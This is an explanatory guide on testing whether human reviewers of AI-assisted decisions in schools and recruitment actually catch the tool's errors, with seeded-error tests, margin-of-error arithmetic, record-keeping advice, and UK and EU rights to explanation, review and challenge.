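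To compare reviewers fairly, an organisation should give them the same cases or assign cases at random. The EDPS checklist recommends recording how often reviewers agree. Some of that agreement will occur by chance. Two reviewers who each accepted 80% of flags at random would agree on 68% of them, because both would accept 64% and both would overturn 4%.

Measuring differences between groups reliably takes more test cases. Suppose 60 of the 90 wrong flags concern pupils who speak English at home and 30 concern pupils who speak another language. If A catches 22 of the 60 (37%) and five of the 30 (17%), her overall rate is still 30%, but pupils who speak another language get much less protection. The difference is 20 points, give or take about 18, so it is probably real but could be very small.

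According to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, the ICO expects employers that automate recruitment decisions to review them for bias every month. A small employer will rarely have enough cases in one month to detect bias, so it should also combine the results over a year. It also helps to look for ways bias could arise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a recruitment system that transcribes and then evaluates applicants' answers. If it transcribes some applicants less accurately, a reviewer who reads only the transcripts will repeat the error.

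### Finding the right answers

An organisation can have a panel judge past cases again. Two experienced people judge each file separately, without seeing the tool's output or the reviewer's decision, and a third settles any disagreement. The panel may also be wrong. *Beyond accuracy* compared an AI's labels with those of human coders and warns that the coders' labels "are themselves judgements". If panel members disagree on one file in five, a reviewer who disagrees with the panel's verdict on one in ten has not necessarily made a mistake.

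The panel must examine accepted outputs as well as overrides. The EDPS checklist suggests auditing a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes. Suppose the panel checks all 34 of A's overrides and a random quarter of the 136 flags she accepted. It finds 27 wrong flags among the overrides and 16 among the 34 accepted flags it sampled. Multiplying the 16 by four gives an estimate of about 64 wrong flags among all those she accepted, so A's catch rate is 27/(27 + 64), or about 30%. If the authority forgot to multiply by four, it would get 27/(27 + 16), or 63%, about twice the correct estimate.

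A panel can judge whether an applicant has the experience a job requires, but it cannot know whether a pupil will fail next summer, so it can only judge whether flagging the pupil was reasonable on the evidence available. The authority should therefore save the file as it stood on the day of the review, so that nobody judges the reviewer with hindsight. End-of-term marks can serve as an early outcome, as long as the authority later checks that they predicted the final results.

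Testing whether reviewers catch errors is harder when the decision changes the outcome. Suppose a tool flags 170 pupils as likely to fail, and 80 of them would fail without help. If tutoring keeps 30 of those 80 from failing, 120 flags will look wrong at the end of the year instead of 90, and a reviewer who accepted the flags for those 30 pupils will look careless.

One solution is to choose people at random where a choice is unavoidable. If there are more confirmed flags than tutoring places, the authority can allocate the places by lottery among pupils with similar needs. The failure rate among pupils without a place shows how often flagged pupils fail without help. The lottery is fair only if the shortage is real. An employer can interview ten applicants chosen at random from the 160 whose applications went unread because its tool ranked them too low. The interviewers should not see the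 tool's scores. This gives ten people an extra chance and takes little from anyone else, although an interview still doesn't show how they would have done the job.

Another solution is to record the tool's recommendation in every case but show it to the reviewer only in randomly chosen ones. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes trials of this kind. Comparing how people fared in the two sets of cases shows whether seeing the recommendation led to better outcomes, even if nobody knows the right decision for any one person. The trial of the child protection score in Colorado worked on a similar principle and had to include thousands of children.

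### A seeded-error test, step by step

A smaller organisation can avoid much of this difficulty by creating the mistakes itself. A *seeded error* is a deliberately wrong output placed among real ones to test whether reviewers notice it. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, suggests something similar under the name "mystery shopping", which uses deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. (The ICO's functions have since moved to a new body, the Information Commission.) The test could work as follows:

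1. Write down the number of errors, the sampling method and the pass mark before starting. The ICO toolkit asks for a documented plan with target accuracy rates and an acceptable tolerance.
2. Copy the kinds of mistake the tool really makes. Include errors of judgement as well as wrong data, because people catch swapped digits far more often than misapplied rules.
3. Ask experienced staff to judge the files without the tool's output. If they cannot find the right answer either, leave the case out.
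4. Put the errors in copies of closed files, change the names and dates, and block the system from sending letters or updating records. If the test has to use a live case, someone else must decide that case from the correct output before anything takes effect.
5. Mix the errors with ordinary cases at about the tool's normal error rate. Reviewers who find that half the outputs are wrong will quickly become suspicious.
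6. Record whether the reviewer overturned each wrong output, for what reason and how quickly. An override for an unrelated reason does not count as a catch.
7. Count the right outputs that reviewers overturned during the same period.
8. Remove the test cases from the records and show reviewers what they missed.

Suppose reviewers catch 15 of 50 seeded errors, or 30%. With *p* for the share caught and *n* for the number of errors, the usual 95% margin is:

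margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/50) ≈ 0.13

The result is therefore 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 43%. Halving that range would take four times as many errors. If 5% of cases contain errors, a test with 50 errors needs 1,000 cases, which would take one person reviewing 70 cases a day more than 14 days.

The margin of error is also too narrow if a few people reviewed all the cases. Fifty errors split among five reviewers give less information than the same number split among 50 reviewers, because each person tends to repeat the same habits.

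The overall rate of 30% can hide a specific weakness. The 15 catches might consist of 12 out of 20 wrong dates and three out of 30 misapplied criteria. Reviewers with those results are fairly good at checking data but very poor at checking judgement.

A low catch rate can also reflect too little checking rather than poor judgement. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer, not people, on financial briefs with planted errors, such as a figure from the wrong period or another company. The reviewer caught a third of the errors when it could look up only one line of the accounts, and all of them when it had nine lookups. An organisation can test for the same effect by giving some of its reviewers more time per file.

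### Consent and trust among the staff

A seeded-error test deceives employees and measures their work, so they could reasonably resent it. Asking each of them for consent doesn't solve the problem, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. It is more honest to tell everyone in advance that tests will take place, what they are for and who will see the results, without revealing which cases are tests. In countries where staff representatives have a say over monitoring, the employer may need their agreement first.

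If a test is announced, reviewers will take more care during it, so a single test week will seriously overstate how well they normally catch errors. This matters less if a few seeded errors appear throughout the year, because the extra care then becomes part of the normal process. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends regular seeded errors partly to give reviewers practice in checking.

Planting too many errors could teach reviewers to distrust a good tool. Reviewers might also dismiss a strange but genuine case as another test. The EDPS checklist recommends planting errors only when doing so harms neither the people affected nor the reviewers' performance. Staff should therefore treat every case as real, and the organisation should check that reviewers do not overturn more correct outputs after testing begins.

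Individual results are a poor basis for discipline. A reviewer who catches one of five seeded errors has a measured detection rate of 20%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The EDPS checklist says failures should lead to a search for causes, "not scapegoating". The Dutch regulator's consultation text, quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*, says responsibility "should not lie with the assessor alone" and recommends involving reviewers in designing the process. Reviewers could help write seeded errors for another team, because they know which mistakes look convincing.

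### Why a first-week test can mislead

People change how they use a tool as they get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with this. They separate the effect of seeing a tool for the first time from the effect of having used it repeatedly. Suppose a school authority compares four groups of reviewers in week 12:

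| Group | Right decisions in week 12 |
|---|---:|
| Never had the tool | 70% |
| Sees it for the first time that week | 76% |
| Has used it since week 1 | 68% |
| Used it until week 11, then lost it | 66% |

The *immediate effect* is 76 − 70, a gain of six points. The *habituation effect* is 68 − 76, a loss of eight. The overall effect is their sum, a loss of two points. A test in the first week would have found the gain and led to the approval of a tool that later made decisions worse. The *skilling effect*, in the last row, is 66 − 70, so reviewers became four points worse at working alone.

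A first-week test could also lead an organisation to reject a tool that would have helped, because new users may do badly until they learn where it fails.

Overall accuracy can also rise while the review gets worse. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time. A reviewer agrees with it in 70% of cases at first and 90% later, regardless of whether it is right. The reviewer's accuracy rises from 66% to 82%, because most of the extra agreement is with correct outputs. But the share of wrong outputs caught falls from 30% to 10%. An organisation that measured only accuracy would think its reviewers were improving.

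Wang and Baiocchi present methods and simulations rather than data from real workplaces, and they assume a fixed tool that gives a single recommendation. They do not cover written assessments from language models, although they think the same concepts apply.

Their preferred trial randomly assigns some reviewers always to have the tool, some never to have it, and others to gain or lose it at different times. A simpler trial chooses at random, case by case, whether to show the tool's output. Reviewers in the simpler trial see the output less often than they would in normal use, so they may not develop the same habits. In one simulation of growing automation bias, however, the preferred trial estimated the average effect better only when it had at least 175 reviewers, or about 3,700 when past use had a weaker influence. It would be too large for most schools and employers.

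Even a small organisation can test whether reviewers catch fewer errors after using the tool for a few months. It can introduce the tool to half of its reviewers in January and the other half in April, then give both halves the same seeded errors in late April. If the experienced users catch fewer, a busy month cannot explain the difference, because both halves worked through it. The organisation should repeat the test after any major update to the tool, since reviewers may be looking for mistakes the tool no longer makes.

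### The record to keep for each case

The record of human involvement that the ICO wants is most useful if it contains:

- the tool's version and its output, exactly as the reviewer saw it;
- the evidence the reviewer opened, and when;
- the reviewer's own judgement, if they made one before seeing the output;
- the final decision, the reason for it and the reviewer's name or staff number;
- the time of the decision and the time it took effect;
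- any later correction, with its cause.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a reason for agreement as well as for disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements. When both require a reason, reviewers have no incentive to accept an output just to avoid the paperwork. An auditor can check a reason such as "Attendance down from 96% to 81% since November, form tutor also worried", but "Reviewed and agreed" gives no reason to check. If each reason takes 40 seconds to write, the 170 flags will add just under two hours of work.

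Reviewers can paste in stock phrases or let a language model write their reasons, so the auditor should compare a sample of the reasons with the files. The review records can help an employer rebut Colorado's presumption that a score influenced the decision. They also contain personal data about the people reviewed and the staff, so the organisation needs to limit who can read them and decide when to delete them.

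### When to redesign the review or withdraw the tool

No source gives a pass mark that suits every decision. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. The organisation should therefore set its pass mark before the test and allow for the margin of error. If the pass mark is 60%, catching 15 of 50 errors (30%, give or take 13 points) is a clear failure, because even the top of the range is below 60%. Catching 28 of 50 (56%, give or take 14 points) is inconclusive, because the range includes 60%, and the organisation needs to test more cases.

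Different failures call for different changes:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch the errors when working alone but miss them when they see the output | Show the output later, or hide it in such cases |
| Reviewers miss the errors either way | Give them better evidence or training, or choose other reviewers |
| Reviewers catch fewer errors as the day goes on | Cut the number of cases per shift |
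| Reviewers overturn right and wrong outputs equally often | Find out what they base their overrides on, because the overrides are adding nothing |
| Reviewers decide without opening the files | Treat the decisions as solely automated until this changes |

The organisation should withdraw the tool if reviewers constantly have to correct it, or if a redesigned review fails again and the remaining mistakes are serious or mainly affect one group. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) similarly warns that a system making solely automated decisions may itself be faulty if reviewers regularly change its decisions when people object.

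A reviewer can improve on the tool's results even when the organisation would do better without the tool. Suppose the school authority counts a missed pupil as three times as bad as a false flag. The tool alone then has an error score of 150 (90 false flags plus three times 20 missed pupils), and the tool with Reviewer A scores 144, so her review helps. But if teachers working without the tool would wrongly refer 40 pupils and miss 30, they would score 130, which is better than either. The EDPS checklist's advice to test reviewers periodically without the system matters because otherwise the organisation doesn't know what it would lose by switching the tool off.

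Someone must also be able to switch off the AI tool. In the recruitment example from *Keeping an Eye on AI*, the people assessing applicants can ignore the AI's evaluation in a single case, while those who oversee the whole system can stop the system itself. The ICO toolkit recommends having a fallback, such as a manual process, and agreeing how long it can replace the tool while developers fix the fault. An employer that has already dismissed the staff who could do the work manually will find it very hard to withdraw the tool.

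Withdrawal does not correct the decisions already made. If reviewers usually missed a certain mistake in the test, such as marking applicants down for career breaks, the organisation should search its case records for the same pattern and reopen those cases, starting with those where the person is still disadvantaged by the decision.

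## Handling a challenge from the person affected

Testing can reveal a tool's common mistakes, but sometimes only the person affected can spot a mistake in their own case. Suppose the applicant who scored 41 for the sales job had sold phones for three years under the title "customer adviser". The tool found no sales experience in her CV, and the employer rejected her without anyone opening her file. That decision was solely automated, so a UK employer must give her the safeguards in Article 22C of the UK GDPR.

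### Four safeguards and a one-month limit

The four safeguards are information about the decision, a chance to make representations (give her point of view and add evidence), human intervention on request, and a way to contest the decision. She should get the information without asking, because she needs it to use the other three. The ICO's draft guidance recognises that people may use those three at the same time, so a single email from her can be enough to use them all.

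The employer must act on her request without undue delay and within a month of receiving it. It can take two more months if the request is complex or she makes several, but it must tell her about the delay and explain why within the first month.

A month can still be too long, because an employer that fills the job in three weeks could reply on time and have nothing left to offer her. The ICO wants organisations to consider how far people can still reverse a decision's effects in the time available. An employer could send automated rejections before interviews begin and hold a few interview places for people whose challenges succeed.

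The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which created Article 22C, lets ministers add safeguards and specify how and when organisations must provide the existing ones. It also has separate rules for the police, who can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, even if the person affected doesn't know about the decision.

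Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules do not apply retroactively, so someone rejected in January 2026 has to rely on the old Article 22.

### What the notice should contain

The ICO wants the notice to explain this particular decision, not repeat the general privacy notice. It should cover the outcome and its effect, the factors that contributed, whether the organisation used profiling, whether another organisation's data influenced the result, and how to object. The employer could write:

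> We have not selected you for interview. Software made this decision by profiling your CV and skills test, and nobody read your application. It gave you 41 out of 100. We are interviewing only from the 40 highest scorers, who all scored 58 or more. Your score was low mainly because the software found no sales experience in your CV. With three years' experience, you would have scored about 63. We used no data from other organisations. If you disagree or want to add anything, you can reply to this email and a recruiter will review your application. If you reply by 12 March, we can still interview you.

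The explanation about sales experience helps her most, because it identifies the fact she needs to dispute. If the employer had written only that she "did not meet our criteria", she might have sent more evidence about her exam results, which had not affected the decision. The ICO warns that unclear information can lead people to make unnecessary requests.

An employer can write this notice only if the system records what affected each score. The ICO recommends an audit trail of the key decision points, so an employer should check that a tool provides one before buying it.

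### Reviewing the application again

Human intervention, unlike human involvement, comes after the decision, when the person affected asks for it. The second reviewer needs much the same authority, training and information as someone who reviews cases before the decision. Spot checks do not count, because the person affected must be able to request the review.

If a rejection in March was solely automated, a careful review in April doesn't change its legal status. In the EU, the employer would still have needed an exception to make the original decision.

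For the rejected applicant, the review could work like this:

1. A colleague gives the reviewer her application, her skills test, the job criteria and her reply, but not her score.
2. The colleague adds a few applications that scored just above and below 58, also without their scores.
3. The reviewer decides whether she should have an interview and writes down why.
4. The reviewer then looks at her score and the reasons for it, and finds out why they differ from the reviewer's own judgement.
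5. The reviewer makes the final decision and reports any fault to whoever manages the tool.

The ICO says the reviewer needs all the relevant data and original facts that the system used, as well as any new evidence from the applicant. It does not prescribe showing the evidence before the score. The score is hidden at first because, in the trainee teacher experiment, people who saw wrong AI advice before forming a view made more mistakes. A reviewer who starts with the score of 41 may look for reasons to confirm it, and the missing sales experience is an easy one to find. The reviewer still needs to see the score later, because without it they could correct the applicant's result but not discover that the tool misreads the title "customer adviser".

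Without the other applications as a standard, a reviewer who reads one decent application and a persuasive email could be too generous, which would be unfair to similar applicants who did not object. The employer should also search the other rejected applications for similar job titles, as it would after finding a mistake in testing.

### A reply that answers the challenge

In a reasoned reply, the reviewer identifies what they considered, answers each point the person made, and gives the outcome and the reason for it. A reply that says only "We have carefully reviewed your application and our decision stands" doesn't show that anyone read their email.

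If her challenge succeeds, the employer could write: "You are right that your work as a customer adviser was sales experience. Our software missed it. We would like to interview you on 18 March." If it fails, the reply could be: "We accept that you have three years' sales experience. We are still not offering you an interview because the job requires experience of selling to businesses, and all your experience is with individual customers."

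The second reply is useful only if selling to businesses was one of the original criteria and the employer applied it to everyone. A reviewer who finds a new reason for every rejection is defending the result rather than reviewing it. The employer should also tell her how to take the matter further.

### What people in the EU can ask to have explained

Article 22(3) of the EU GDPR gives people similar rights to object and obtain a human review, but it does not mention a right to an explanation. That right comes mainly from Article 15(1)(h), which lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

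The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, clarified what this means. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. It also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

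An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling refused to act. A second court appointed an expert, who said CK needed the mathematical formula, the value given to each factor, and a list of scores covering the six months before and after her own.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company also couldn't use the complexity of the process as a reason not to explain it.

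The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. The employer's statement about three years of sales experience does this. But one such statement can be true and still leave out something important. If being ten years younger would also have raised the applicant's score to 63, she would want to know that too.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the information includes other people's data. A country cannot have a rule, as Austria did, that trade secrets generally override the right of access.

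This procedure protects legitimate secrets, but it can be slow. The Court of Justice ruled in CK's case more than five years after she won in Austria. The procedure can also work faster. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information. UK courts do not have to follow the judgment, but in its draft the ICO asks organisations to give a similar explanation without waiting for a request.

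### Article 86 of the AI Act

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* reproduces the EU AI Act's own right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, apart from systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

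Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so an applicant whose score influenced a recruiter can invoke it even if the recruiter read the whole file. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it matters most for AI-assisted decisions.

It is unclear whether people can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, which confirms the postponement described earlier. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is not in those sections, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed, and do not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. A deployer could argue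 that no system counts as high-risk before then. Giving the explanation now would avoid that argument and take little work if the reviewer keeps good notes.

Even when it clearly applies, Article 86 gives people an explanation, not a second review.

### How a claim of human review can reduce someone's rights

The applicant who scored 84 had an interview before the employer rejected her. If the recruiter's review was real, she has no right to the Article 22C safeguards, even though the score may have shaped the recruiter's opinion of her.

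| What the applicant can get | UK, solely automated | UK, AI-assisted | EU, solely automated | EU, AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation of the decision | Yes, without asking | No specific right | Yes, on request | Yes for high-risk systems, once Article 86 clearly applies |
| A human review on request | Yes | No specific right | Yes, if the employer relied on a contract or consent | No specific right |
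| A copy of her data, including the score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

It may be reasonable to treat the two applicants differently, because someone has already considered the interviewed applicant's case and a second review would take time without necessarily improving the decision. But she should still get an explanation, since a careful reviewer can also be misled by a wrong score.

The larger problem is that the employer decides how to describe its own process. If it tells the applicant who scored 41 that "a recruiter reviewed your application", she will probably assume that she has no right to a human review, and she cannot see that nobody opened the file. Employers therefore have a reason to exaggerate the human's role, though many may believe their own description, given how often the ICO found that they misjudged that role. This is less of a problem in Colorado, where a person can request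 human review of an adverse decision that the system materially influenced, even if someone was involved beforehand.

### Other ways to challenge an AI-assisted decision

Falling outside the rules on automated decisions does not free an organisation from every duty. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, notes that wider data protection law and other public sector rules will often still require human review and transparency. In the UK, the main routes are:

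| Route | What it can achieve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Data access request | A copy of the score and the data behind it, and then correction of wrong facts | Does not reopen the decision |
| Data protection complaint | A response from the organisation, and possibly an investigation by the regulator | The regulator does not decide who deserves a job or a school place |
| Discrimination claim | Compensation | The unfair treatment must relate to a protected characteristic, such as sex, race or disability |
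| Internal appeal or complaint | A fresh decision about a dismissal, grade or school place | Job applicants often have no appeal |
| Judicial review | A court order cancelling a public body's unlawful decision | The court examines lawfulness, not whether it would have decided differently |

A data access request is usually the best place to start, because it can provide evidence for the other routes. The applicant should ask for her score, the data behind it, any notes about her and any record of when someone opened her file. If the employer has no notes and no record of anyone opening her file, she has good grounds to dispute the claim that a person reviewed it. Rijo says access requests are how most people discover that an organisation has made an automated decision about them.

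She can also complain to the employer about how it used her data. UK organisations have had new duties for handling such complaints since 19 June 2026, according to *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland.

Discrimination law applies whether a person or a system made the decision. If the tool marks applicants down for career breaks, a woman could argue that this disadvantages women more than men, and the employer would have to justify it. But she knows only her own result, so she may need the employer's figures for all applicants to show a pattern.

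### What an official should know about the system

Judicial review matters most when an official at a public body makes an AI-assisted decision, such as refusing someone a service. Under UK common law, the official must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed for the decision. This duty comes from a 1976 case about schools in Tameside.

Tameside's newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools rather than replace them with comprehensives. Teachers threatened not to help select pupils for the grammar schools. The education secretary ordered the council to go ahead with the comprehensives, arguing that it could not arrange the selection in time. He lost the case, partly because he had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without the teachers.

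Huq would extend this duty to cover the AI system itself. How much the official must find out should depend on the legal power and on how heavily the official relies on the system. On this view, even an official who has read the case file carefully should know whether anyone has tested a risk score on similar people before refusing help because of it.

The main obstacle to a challenge is that courts leave public bodies a lot of freedom to decide what to investigate. In a 2014 case brought by the Plantagenet Alliance, the court held that failing to make further inquiries is not unlawful just because they would have been sensible or desirable. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny when fundamental rights are at risk.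 Huq thinks the existing standard can work, because when an official relies heavily on a system, information about that system becomes central to a rational decision.

Huq's version would require less of the courts, but claimants would still find it hard to win if an official could plausibly say that the score was one factor among many. Huq is also arguing for how the duty should apply, not describing a settled rule. The law firm Browne Jacobson reaches a similar practical conclusion in *AI in local decision making*: a council that cannot explain the origin, relevance or quality of important inputs may struggle to defend its decision.

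Public bodies must also consider how their policies affect equality. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines this duty and the Tameside duty as possible ways to challenge a body that fails to collect information about its systems' wider effects. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the equality duty by not checking whether its facial recognition software was biased, even though officers reviewed the matches.

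### When the person is a child

A child has the same data protection rights as an adult. In the UK, a child who understands those rights can use them directly or authorise a parent to act. If the child is too young to understand them, a parent can normally act for the child. In Scotland, the law presumes that children aged 12 or over understand enough to use their rights.

Article 12 of the GDPR requires clear and plain language, particularly in information addressed to a child. A school could tell a 12-year-old: "The computer put you in set 3 for maths because of your last two tests. If you think that's wrong, tell Ms Khan and she will look again." The school could give her parents a fuller version with the scores and the deadline for a reply.

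If the software placed the girl in set 3 without a teacher checking, and the placement has a significant effect on her, the school must provide the Article 22C safeguards. If a teacher checked the suggestion properly, the parents can still ask for her data and use the school's complaints procedure. England has no special appeal for set placements, although parents can appeal to an independent panel if a state school refuses their child a place.

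The second reviewer should be a teacher who did not make the first decision. The teacher should see the girl's recent work and anything that affected her tests, such as illness, before looking at the suggested set. If the evidence is unclear, a few weeks in the higher set would show more than another look at the same marks. The school should act quickly, since a month's delay could make it harder for her to catch up with the higher set's work.

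### Why few challenges do not prove few errors

There seem to be no reliable published figures on how often people challenge decisions under these rules, or how often they win. The UK safeguards are also less than a year old. An organisation therefore has no national success rate to compare with its own.

The number of challenges also reveals little about the number of mistakes. Suppose an employer automatically rejects 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Ten of the 100 object, as do ten of the other 900. A good reviewer upholds eight of the ten justified challenges and none of the others. The share of mistakes corrected is:

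share of wrongly rejected people who object × share of their challenges that succeed = 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%

The employer's records show 20 challenges and eight mistakes, which suggests an error rate of 0.8%. The real rate is 10%, and 92 mistakes remain. The employer would overestimate the error rate if it took the 40% success rate of challenges to mean that 40% of all its rejections were wrong.

People may not object because they don't know there is anything to object to. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them, and that gaps between regulators will leave some people without redress. Others may not understand the notice, may have found another job, or may be afraid of annoying an employer. These obstacles could affect some groups more than others, so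 corrections may go mainly to people who are confident and have time.

A random sample of unchallenged rejections would give a better estimate. In this example, about nine in every 100 would be wrong.
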